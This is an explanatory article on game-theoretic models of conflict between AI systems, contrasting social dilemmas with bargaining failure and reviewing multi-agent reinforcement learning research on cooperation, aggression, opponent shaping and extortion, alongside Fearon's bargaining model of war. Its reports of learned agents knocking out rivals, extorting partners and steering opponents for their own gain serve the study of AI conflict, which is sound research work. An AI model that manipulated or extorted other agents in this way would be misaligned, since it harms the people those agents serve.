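# Social dilemmas and bargaining failure as models of catastrophic conflict between AI systems

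## What is the difference between a social dilemma and a bargaining failure?

Social dilemmas and bargaining failures are two models from game theory of how parties that could all gain by cooperating end up worse off than they need be. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each party has a reason to defect, as when fishing fleets empty a sea they all depend on. In a bargaining failure, some agreement would leave every party better off, but the parties do not settle on one or cannot secure it, as when two states fight over land they could have divided. Researchers who study cooperation among learning AI agents have worked mostly with social dilemmas. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind adapted the model to deep reinforcement learning in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still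 build test environments on it in *SocialJax*. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems, objects that such environments "fail to capture some essential hurdles for cooperation" because they contain one outcome that everyone recognises as cooperative, whereas real parties often disagree about which outcome that should be. Stefan Torges (2021), writing for CLR in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, counts catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems as an existential risk and argues that successfully aligning those systems would not sufficiently address it.

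### Payoffs, equilibria and learning

Game theory describes an interaction by its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs that each combination of strategies gives them. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, including any concern the player has for others. Only comparisons between payoffs matter, so a player prefers −1 to −3 just as it prefers 3 to 1.

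A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In the notation of Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on learning agents in social dilemmas, the condition is

u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*)

for every player i and every alternative strategy s_i, where u_i is the player's payoff, s_i* its equilibrium strategy and s_−i* the strategies of everyone else. This is a condition of stability and nothing more. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it, so game theorists need a separate test for waste. An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, when no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. Social dilemmas and bargaining failures both produce outcomes that fail this test.

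In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes) to collect more reward over time. The rewards serve as the payoffs of a game. When several such agents learn in one environment, the process is called multi-agent reinforcement learning, and each agent's environment changes as the others learn. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained did not reason about each other's learning; each treated the other as part of the environment. This procedure does not guarantee that the agents will reach an efficient outcome, or even an equilibrium.

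### The social dilemma

In the simplest case two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, and four numbers describe the game. Both players get R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a set of conditions in 2002 that both sides of the dispute have adopted: Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind use them, and so does Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, CLR's research agenda. The game is a social dilemma if all four hold:

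- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.
- Greed, T − R, or fear, P − S, is positive.

The condition 2R > T + S ensures that two players who meet repeatedly do better by both cooperating each time than by taking turns exploiting each other. Without it, "cooperation" would no longer be the obvious name for what they should do. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) traces the condition to a 1965 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which used it to rule out this turn-taking.

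The psychologist Robyn Dawes required each player in a social dilemma to have a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. Only one of the three games below meets that requirement. Fatima and colleagues follow a looser definition by Liebrand that includes all three. The table gives the payoffs, with the first player's number first in each pair.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the second defects | Only the first defects | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
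|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 1, −2 | −10, −10 | 1 | −8 |

In the usual version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects can each stay silent or inform on the other. Informing shortens a suspect's prison sentence from 1 year to 0 if the other stays silent, and from 3 years to 2 if the other informs. Each suspect therefore informs whatever it expects the other to do, and this mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would have preferred mutual silence. Clifton mentions arms races as the best-known application. Both states would gain from disarming, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up. Baumann points out that when the game is repeated, the prospect of retaliation in later rounds can outweigh the immediate gain from defecting,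 and mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium as well.

Stag Hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. Greed gives neither hunter a reason to defect, because a hunter who expects the other to go for the stag does best to join in (3 against 2). A hunter might still defect out of fear that the other will. If q is the probability that the other hunter cooperates, the expected payoff is 3q from going for the stag and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from going for the hare. The stag is the better choice only when q is above one half. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria (there is also a mixed one, in which each hunter tosses a coin). Both hunters prefer mutual cooperation, so they need confidence in each other but have nothing to bargain over.

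In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can cooperate by swerving, which loses face, or defect by driving on. A driver does better to drive on if the other swerves (1 rather than 0) and to swerve if the other drives on (−2 rather than −10). The game therefore has two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver swerves and the other drives on. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability q, the expected payoff is −2(1 − q) from swerving and q − 10(1 − q) from driving on, and these are equal when q is 8/9. Each driver then drives on one time in nine, so they crash on average once in 81 meetings, and each averages roughly −0.22, compared with 0 if both always swerved. Clifton notes that the drivers can also crash because they fail to coordinate on an equilibrium. If each acts on the equilibrium it prefers, both drive on.

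Clifton's version of Chicken has −1 where the table has −2. With −1, T + S and 2R are both 0, so the game just misses the condition 2R > T + S. The same is true of Fatima and colleagues' example of Chicken, though their looser definition allows it. No argument depends on the choice between −1 and −2. With −2, two drivers who took turns swerving would average −0.5 each, so mutual swerving, which gives each of them 0, is clearly better.

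### Public goods and commons

Most of the social dilemmas that worry governments have many players. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) describe the general pattern, in which everyone benefits from collective action, but any one individual would gain even more by not contributing, provided the others still do. A public goods game models this with numerical payoffs.

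Five players hold 10 units each. Each decides how much to put into a common pot, the organiser doubles whatever is in the pot, and all five share the result equally, including those who gave nothing. If player i gives c_i, that player ends with

10 − c_i + 0.4 × (total contributions).

Each unit put into the pot is doubled and divided among the five players, so the giver gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. The other four players together gain 1.6, which leaves the group as a whole with a gain of 1. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 50 to 100 and each player ends with 20, compared with 10 if nobody gives.

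Suppose four players give everything and one gives nothing. The pot grows from 40 to 80, each share is 16, and the free-rider ends with 26. If only one player gives everything, that player ends with 4 and the other four with 14. Defecting thus gains a player 6 whether the other four all cooperate (26 against 20) or all defect (10 against 4). Greed and fear are both present and equally strong, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody gives. In principle, three players could partly solve the problem by binding themselves to give everything. Each would end with 12, better than the 10 they get when nobody gives, though the two free-riders would end with 22.

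In a commons problem, the same incentive leads people to use up a shared resource. Suppose five fleets share a fishery, and each extra tonne earns the fleet that lands it 1 unit now but destroys 2 units' worth of future catches, a loss all five share equally. The fleet gains 1 unit and loses 0.4 in future catches, so it lands the fish. The other four lose 1.6 between them. The figures are the same as in the public goods game, with a tonne landed in place of a unit withheld. Economists call it the tragedy of the commons when users of a shared resource go on like this until they have ruined it. Fatima and colleagues list overfishing, overgrazing and deforestation as examples. Baumann adds climate change, to which each country contributes little enough that it can hope the others will cut emissions instead. DeepMind's early interest was in the same area. Its post about the 2017 research, *Understanding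 Agent Cooperation*, presents the work as a way to understand and control complex systems such as the economy, traffic and environmental challenges.

### The bargaining problem

In all these games it is plain what cooperating would consist of. The player stays silent, hunts the stag, swerves, pays in or leaves the fish alone. Baumann observes that in many situations this is not obvious, because there are several ways to share what cooperation yields. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a bargaining problem accordingly, as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. (Chicken meets this definition as well as that of a social dilemma.)

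The basic example of a bargaining problem is the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach, the other prefers Stravinsky, and neither gets anything out of going alone.

| | Second goes to Bach | Second goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither friend has a reason to cheat, so the greed and fear found in the Prisoner's Dilemma are absent. If both are going to Bach, switching to Stravinsky would cut the second friend's payoff from 2 to 0, even though that friend prefers Stravinsky. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and both of these outcomes are efficient.

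The friends can still miss each other. If each holds out for their favourite, the first sits alone at Bach and the second alone at Stravinsky, and both get 0. They also get 0 if both give way, because each then goes alone to the other's favourite. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each friend goes to their preferred concert three times in five. They then meet on only 48 per cent of evenings and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get if they always met at the other's favourite. Stastny and colleagues note that a coin toss both can see solves this game in a way that seems fair to everyone, with 2.5 each on average. But the friends have to agree to let the coin decide, and the even split looks natural here only because the game treats the two players alike.

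A more general description, which Baumann also gives, starts from the set of all agreements the parties could reach and adds a disagreement payoff for each party, which is what it gets if they reach none. These payoffs are both 0 in Bach or Stravinsky, but they are often unequal. Suppose two firms could earn 100 from a joint project, and the first would earn 30 and the second 20 if talks broke down. Many divisions give the first firm more than 30 and the second more than 20, and both firms would prefer any of these to no deal. The second firm may propose 50 each. The first may reply that the fair division is to split equally the extra 50 that the project creates, which gives 55 to itself and 45 to the second. Neither proposal is absurd, and each firm would rather accept the other's than walk away. Each firm also has a reason to raise its own disagreement payoff, because if the first could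 raise its payoff from 30 to 40, the same rule would give it 60.

Bargaining problems also arise in more complex settings. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a study that uses a variant of the board game Diplomacy to test cooperation between language models, contains a simplified board on which two players border the same neutral province. In one efficient equilibrium, everyone disarms after the first player takes the province, and in another, everyone disarms after the second player does. Both equilibria are peaceful, but the players have to agree on one, and if they fail they can end up with an outcome worse than both.

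### How the failures differ

The distinction is easy to lose because one word often covers both. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), for instance, uses "conflict" for any inefficient outcome between parties whose interests partly overlap, which includes wars and lawsuits as well as exhausted fisheries. That broad definition is reasonable for a survey of risks, but anyone who wants to prevent these outcomes needs separate terms for the two problems, since their remedies differ.

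A social dilemma differs from a bargaining failure in whether one party can improve its own outcome by acting alone. In the public goods game, a player who contributes when nobody else does drops from 10 to 4, so mutual defection is an equilibrium. Two friends who end up at separate concerts each get 0, and either could have got 2 by giving way, as long as the other didn't do so at the same time. Neither gives way because each would prefer the other to yield.

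| | Social dilemma | Bargaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Each party gains by defecting, or fears that the others will defect | All parties want an agreement, but they hold out for different ones or cannot secure the one they want |
| Who could fix it | Someone who can change what defection pays: an outside authority, or the parties themselves if they deal with each other repeatedly | Often either party alone, by accepting the other's terms; otherwise someone who can enforce a deal or vouch for the facts |
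| The loss | The gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection: 50 of a possible 100 units in the public goods game | Whatever an agreement would have added to the disagreement payoffs: all 50 extra units in the case of the two firms |

Both kinds of remedy are harder to apply than a table makes them look. Police forces and courts change the payoff from defection, and Baumann credits them with a large fall in violence. But he also reports that neither state control nor privatisation has reliably saved shared resources, and that the most successful arrangements developed locally, with penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence. Giving way solves the friends' bargaining problem only because they can trust each other to turn up. CLR points out that conflict can be an equilibrium when a party cannot make its promises binding or has private information about its strength.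 A party that accepts the other's terms may then not get what those terms promise.

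## What has deep multi-agent reinforcement learning shown about social dilemmas?

Leibo and colleagues defined the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma that unfolds over many moves, in which cooperating and defecting are policies that agents have to learn. For example, a fishing fleet that wants to spare a stock has to work out where to fish and how much each day, without seeing everything the other fleets do, whereas a player in a matrix game cooperates just by picking a row or a column. Their 2017 experiments and later DeepMind studies found that agents trained only on their own rewards often fight over scarce resources or use them up. Researchers have since found several ways to make such agents cooperate. Some change the agents' rewards, while others leave the agents selfish and make defection unprofitable.

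### From a payoff table to a gridworld

Leibo and colleagues built two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, on a two-dimensional grid. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each agent sees up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and at each step it can move in four directions, turn left or right, use a beam or stand still. Formally this is a Markov game, in which the agents' actions together determine everyone's rewards and the probabilities of what the grid will look like next. Each agent tries to maximise

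V = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …],

the expected sum of its rewards r, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With the default γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates V for every available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one so that it keeps exploring.

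In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a fixed time. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set period. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, while a lone wolf may lose it.

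Neither game has a single action that counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues had to classify policies as cooperative or defecting. For Gathering, they measured how often an agent used its beam while both agents were in play. Training with plentiful apples and short exclusions produced peaceful policies, which they labelled cooperative, while training with scarce apples and long exclusions produced aggressive ones, which they labelled defecting. For Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from training with a large capture radius and a large bonus for hunting together, and the defecting policies came from training with a small radius and a small bonus.

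They then treated the choice of a policy as a single move. They sampled a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, ran the game with all four combinations, and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table. They repeated this with newly sampled policies until the average rewards settled. This gave estimates of R, P, S and T for one setting of the game, which they could check against the four conditions for a social dilemma.

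As an invented example of the check, suppose two peaceful policies collect 30 apples each, two aggressive ones collect 20 each, and in a mixed match the aggressor gets 40 and its victim 10. Mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection (30 against 20) and cooperating alone (30 against 10), and 2R (60) is greater than T + S (50). Greed (40 − 30) and fear (20 − 10) are both 10, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the aggressor in a mixed match got only 25, greed would be −5 and the game would be a Stag Hunt. If instead two aggressive policies got only 5 each, fear would be −5 and the game would be Chicken.

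In Gathering, most of the settings that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed is the temptation to knock out the rival and take every apple. The fear is of being peaceful against an aggressive agent, because a peaceful agent then never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents each get some, since they tend to take turns knocking each other out. Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Some settings were not social dilemmas.

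These tables describe only the policies used to build them. Aggressiveness varies continuously, so Leibo and colleagues had to choose cut-offs for cooperation and defection, and a policy that falls between the cut-offs counts as neither.

### Scarcity, patience and skill

After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering used their beams most where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed a rival for a long time. They were mostly peaceful where apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict cost". The term can mislead, because a longer removal hurts the victim but gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, a larger radius and a larger bonus led to more joint captures. The wolves learned to cooperate either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

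One could have predicted much of this from a payoff matrix, but not the effect of larger neural networks, which made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each policy is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity favours defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Two situations with the same payoff matrix can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on which policy is easier to learn.

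Unexpectedly, agents with a higher γ, which care more about the future, defected more readily in both Gathering and Wolfpack. In Gathering this is probably because attacking takes time now but yields apples later. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), by contrast, derives conditions under which reinforcement learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. Whether patience leads to cooperation seems to depend on whether cooperating or defecting has the delayed reward.

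### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a commons problem in which 12 agents gather apples. Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. On each step, an empty spot with more than four apples around it has a 10 per cent chance of growing a new apple. With one or two apples around it, the chance is 1 per cent, and with none it is zero, so a patch the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. The agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

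A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. The group of 12 went through three phases:

- For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved about clumsily and the apples stayed plentiful. Total harvests were close to the highest they would ever reach.
- As the agents became better at finding apples, they stripped the map. At the worst point they had eaten everything about 500 steps into the episode, and they collected less than half as much as when they had been acting at random.
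- From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents learned to shoot each other. With several agents out of the game at any moment, the rest could eat without exhausting the supply. The total rose slightly above its starting level.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often emptied the map before the episode ended. So fighting protected the apples, but the agents fought more than was good for them. To measure this, Perolat and colleagues compared the returns of agents that did and did not use the beam, for every possible mix of the two. After 3,000 episodes, an individual always did better by using the beam, so in equilibrium all 12 agents used it. The average return was highest when seven of them did not use it.

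The beam also let agents claim territory. When only one of the 12 agents had it, that agent kept the others out of one part of the map, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did, while the other 11 usually exhausted the rest. Rewards became more unequal on maps with walled regions and a single entrance, where exclusion is easier. In one such map, where one region was more fertile than the others, the agent that first learned to keep others out stayed ahead permanently. The resource did recover, but because agents removed competitors rather than agreeing to take less.

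### Envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) changed agents' rewards, and the agents did learn to look after a shared resource. The paper used two games with five agents each. Harvest is a commons game similar to the orchard above. Cleanup is a public goods game in which apples grow in a field only if the agents keep a separate body of water clean. Cleaning earns no reward by itself and takes an agent away from the apples. The water starts out so dirty that no apples can grow until an agent cleans it. In both games an agent can also fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and its target loses 50.

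Hughes and colleagues took their reward from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes. If r_i is what agent i earns and N is the number of agents, its adjusted reward is

U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where both sums run over all the other agents j. The α term penalises having less than others, and the β term penalises having more. Hughes and colleagues describe them loosely as envy and guilt. They found their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of the five agents has 14 points and the others have 10, an agent with 10 loses (5/4) × 4 = 5 points to envy, whereas the one with 14 loses only (0.05/4) × 16 = 0.2 points to guilt. Since apples arrive at different times, the two penalty terms compare running totals in which older rewards fade.

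Ordinary selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, a group of five guilty agents earned a high total reward, with two of them settling into regularly cleaning large amounts of waste. Envy made no difference there, because fining an agent for not cleaning does little to make cleaning attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among the five could keep the apples from running out by fining the others when they took too many. The fines wiped out much of what the group gained by preserving the apples.

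Timing explains part of the effect. The damage from over-picking appears long after the apples have been eaten, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the two, whereas envy and guilt penalise defection almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup, the benefit disappeared, and in Harvest, effective policing developed only when envy coincided with the over-picking. They also concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt works only if most of the group has it.

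### Learning to reciprocate

So a developer who controls only one agent cannot rely on guilt, because selfish partners would exploit it. Reciprocity is safer. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two players who use it cooperate throughout, and a defector can exploit it only briefly. But ordinary learning agents seldom discover it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that this is because ordinary learning rules assume the other agent will not change.

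Their method, LOLA, lets each agent take account of how its behaviour will affect what the other agent learns next. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ means the direction in which to change θ₁ so that a quantity rises fastest, and ∇₂ means the same for θ₂. From the point of view of agent 1, the method has four steps:

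1. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ a small distance δ along ∇₁V₁, as if θ₂ were fixed.
2. LOLA assumes instead that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary learning step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the step.
3. Agent 1 then tries to maximise its payoff after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
4. Agent 2's step depends on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can influence it. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and ignoring the way ∇₂V₁ itself changes, gives the LOLA update:

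δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The term before the plus sign is the ordinary learning step. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1 can affect what agent 2 gains from each change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 gains if agent 2 cooperates more. Agent 1 can bring this about by cooperating when agent 2 cooperates and defecting when agent 2 defects, so that agent 2 also gains from cooperating.

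Foerster and colleagues tested this on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for pairs of ordinary learners. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for the ordinary learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, they still averaged −1.17.

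"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tested agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid picking up coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both take every coin they can, their expected score is zero. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. When they had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

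At least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA is attractive to a selfish developer because an agent does better with it whether its partner uses LOLA or ordinary learning. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54, while two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. But step 2 assumes that the partner takes ordinary learning steps, which is false when the partner is also a LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. It also reports that LOLA can push agents away from stable points where learning should settle.

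Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that meets an unknown partner for a single long game, with no time for either to learn. Their method is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT:

1. Before the game, the developer trains one pair of policies to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another pair in which each maximises its own. These serve as the cooperative and the defecting policies.
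2. The agent starts by cooperating. Whenever its partner does something that the cooperative policy would not have done, it simulates many continuations of the game, some from the partner's actual move and some from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
3. The agent adds up these gains. As long as the total stays below a threshold, which allows for errors in the estimates, it goes on cooperating.
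4. If the total crosses the threshold, the agent calculates how many turns of defection would cost the partner more than α times its gains, with α greater than 1. It defects for that many turns, sets the total back to zero and resumes cooperation.

For example, if a partner has gained 3 points by cheating and loses 1 point each turn the agent defects, then with α = 1.5 its losses from punishment have to exceed 4.5 points. The agent therefore defects for five turns, which leaves the partner 2 points worse off than if it had cooperated all along.

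The table gives average results in the Coin Game. "Grim" is a strategy that cooperates until the partner departs from the expected action, then defects forever.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting too | What its partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
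| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Grim fails because it responds to actions rather than their consequences. When two Grim players cooperate in slightly different ways, one soon makes a move the other did not expect, and both then defect for the rest of the game. amTFT ignores deviations that bring the partner no benefit. Lerer and Peysakhovich found a similar pattern in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the opponent. They also trained a selfish agent against fixed partners in the Coin Game. The agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with amTFT.

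The experiments with LOLA and amTFT all used two-player games. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) extended learned reciprocity to groups of five. They found that reciprocating agents could bring about more cooperative outcomes even when the other members were selfish.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

More recent work has tried to do without LOLA's assumptions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces LOLA's second derivatives with a simpler rule that makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit both sides when its past interactions with the other agent have gone well. The researchers prove that existing methods for shaping an opponent implicitly do the same thing, and claim state-of-the-art cooperation and resistance to exploitation across a range of social dilemmas.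 *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) also avoids higher-order derivatives, and offers an explanation of why agents that take each other's learning into account cooperate.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can extort its partner by cooperating in three rounds out of four as long as the partner always cooperates, and defecting permanently otherwise. A partner that gives in averages 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−3) = −1.5, better than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. The extortioner averages −0.75, better than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated. An agent that can shape how its partner learns therefore does best by extorting a partner that simply adapts. But when two agents that can shape each other's learning meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

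Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reproduced this process without building in any model of how the other agent learns. Their agents used sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything that has happened so far and can therefore adjust to a partner mid-game. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed, randomly chosen strategy. They were not told which kind of partner they had.

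The agents learned to cooperate under two different training algorithms. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. The agents ended in mutual defection if they trained only against each other or if they received information about their partner at the start. In both cases, they did not need to work out during the game whom they were playing.

Further experiments tested the causal chain step by step. An agent trained on the random partners learned to find the best response to each within a single game. A new agent trained against that one learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained together, they became steadily more cooperative. Each result matched the theory's prediction, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Weis and colleagues also call the method scalable, but their evidence comes from small networks in a two-player game with two actions, which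 is much simpler than Cleanup or a 12-agent orchard.

Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to large language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model agent steered a learning opponent towards outcomes that favoured the agent in several repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and towards outcomes that were good for both in a repeated Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. The ability to influence how others learn therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. In the experiments of Weis and colleagues, it produced cooperation when both sides had it and extortion when only one did.

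### One recognisable form of cooperation

In each gridworld, as in the simple matrix games, cooperation has one clear meaning: leaving each other in peace, hunting together, sparing the last apples, cleaning the water or picking up coins of one's own colour. The agents may be able to cooperate in several ways, as the wolves did, but they have little reason to disagree about which one to use. Cleanup is the closest to an exception, because each agent would prefer that another did the cleaning.

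Lerer and Peysakhovich explicitly assume that any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and that every such pair divides the total reward in the same way. Without this assumption, they note, the players would also have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains. Stastny and colleagues later found that learning algorithms that do well in social dilemmas can fail when players have to reach such an agreement. Perolat and colleagues point out that their agents could not bargain, seek consensus or appeal to local officials, as people who share a resource do.

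Leaving all this out made the problem much easier to study. Researchers knew in advance what counted as success and could measure it by adding up the agents' rewards. They could make cooperation harder by changing one number, such as the time an apple takes to grow back, and see whether an algorithm still worked. They could also interpret failures, because a low total in Harvest usually means that the agents took too many apples or wasted points on fines. When two negotiators end up with nothing, each may have been holding out for a reasonable deal.

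## Why would capable agents fight when both lose by it?

Two states that fight over territory would both do better to agree on a border that reflects each side's chances of winning and avoid the cost of the war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to do this even when their leaders are rational and take the costs into account. He thought several of the usual explanations didn't answer this question: no world government stops states from attacking each other, a declining power may fear a rising one, and a state may expect to gain more from a war than it loses. Even when all of this is true, the two sides could still settle on terms that each prefers to fighting.

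In an essay, IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, contrasts this way of thinking with an older view that the desire for gain explains war. It traces the newer view to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining: a legal framework for liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. The desire for gain explains why two sides have a dispute, but to explain why they fight over it, one has to find out which of these conditions is missing.

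### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the territory. A therefore expects to get

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a = p − a

from fighting, and B expects to get 1 − p − b.

Suppose a division gives A a share x and B the rest. A prefers it to war if x > p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − b, or x < p + b. So both sides prefer any division with x between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range has a width of a + b, so some acceptable division exists whenever fighting causes losses.

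If p is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. The bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If A takes 0.6, each side ends up 0.1 better off than it would by fighting. If A were stronger, the range would move up, and if war were costlier, it would widen. Fearon points out that a and b measure the cost of war relative to what is at stake, so the same number of casualties counts for less if the territory matters more.

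The result assumes that the states are not fond of gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Some stakes seem indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually pay compensation, bring other issues into the deal or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Clifton gives political scientist Robert Powell's example of two countries, A and B, that let a war simulator they both trust decide who gets a territory. If the territory is worth d, A's chance of winning is p and war costs each side c, then A expects pd from the simulator but only pd − c from a real war, and B also saves c. The textbook chapter *Conflict*, from AI Safety Book, still lists indivisible stakes among the factors that could lead AI agents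 to fight. But such stakes are an obstacle only if the parties cannot trust the lottery or cannot trust each other to honour the result.

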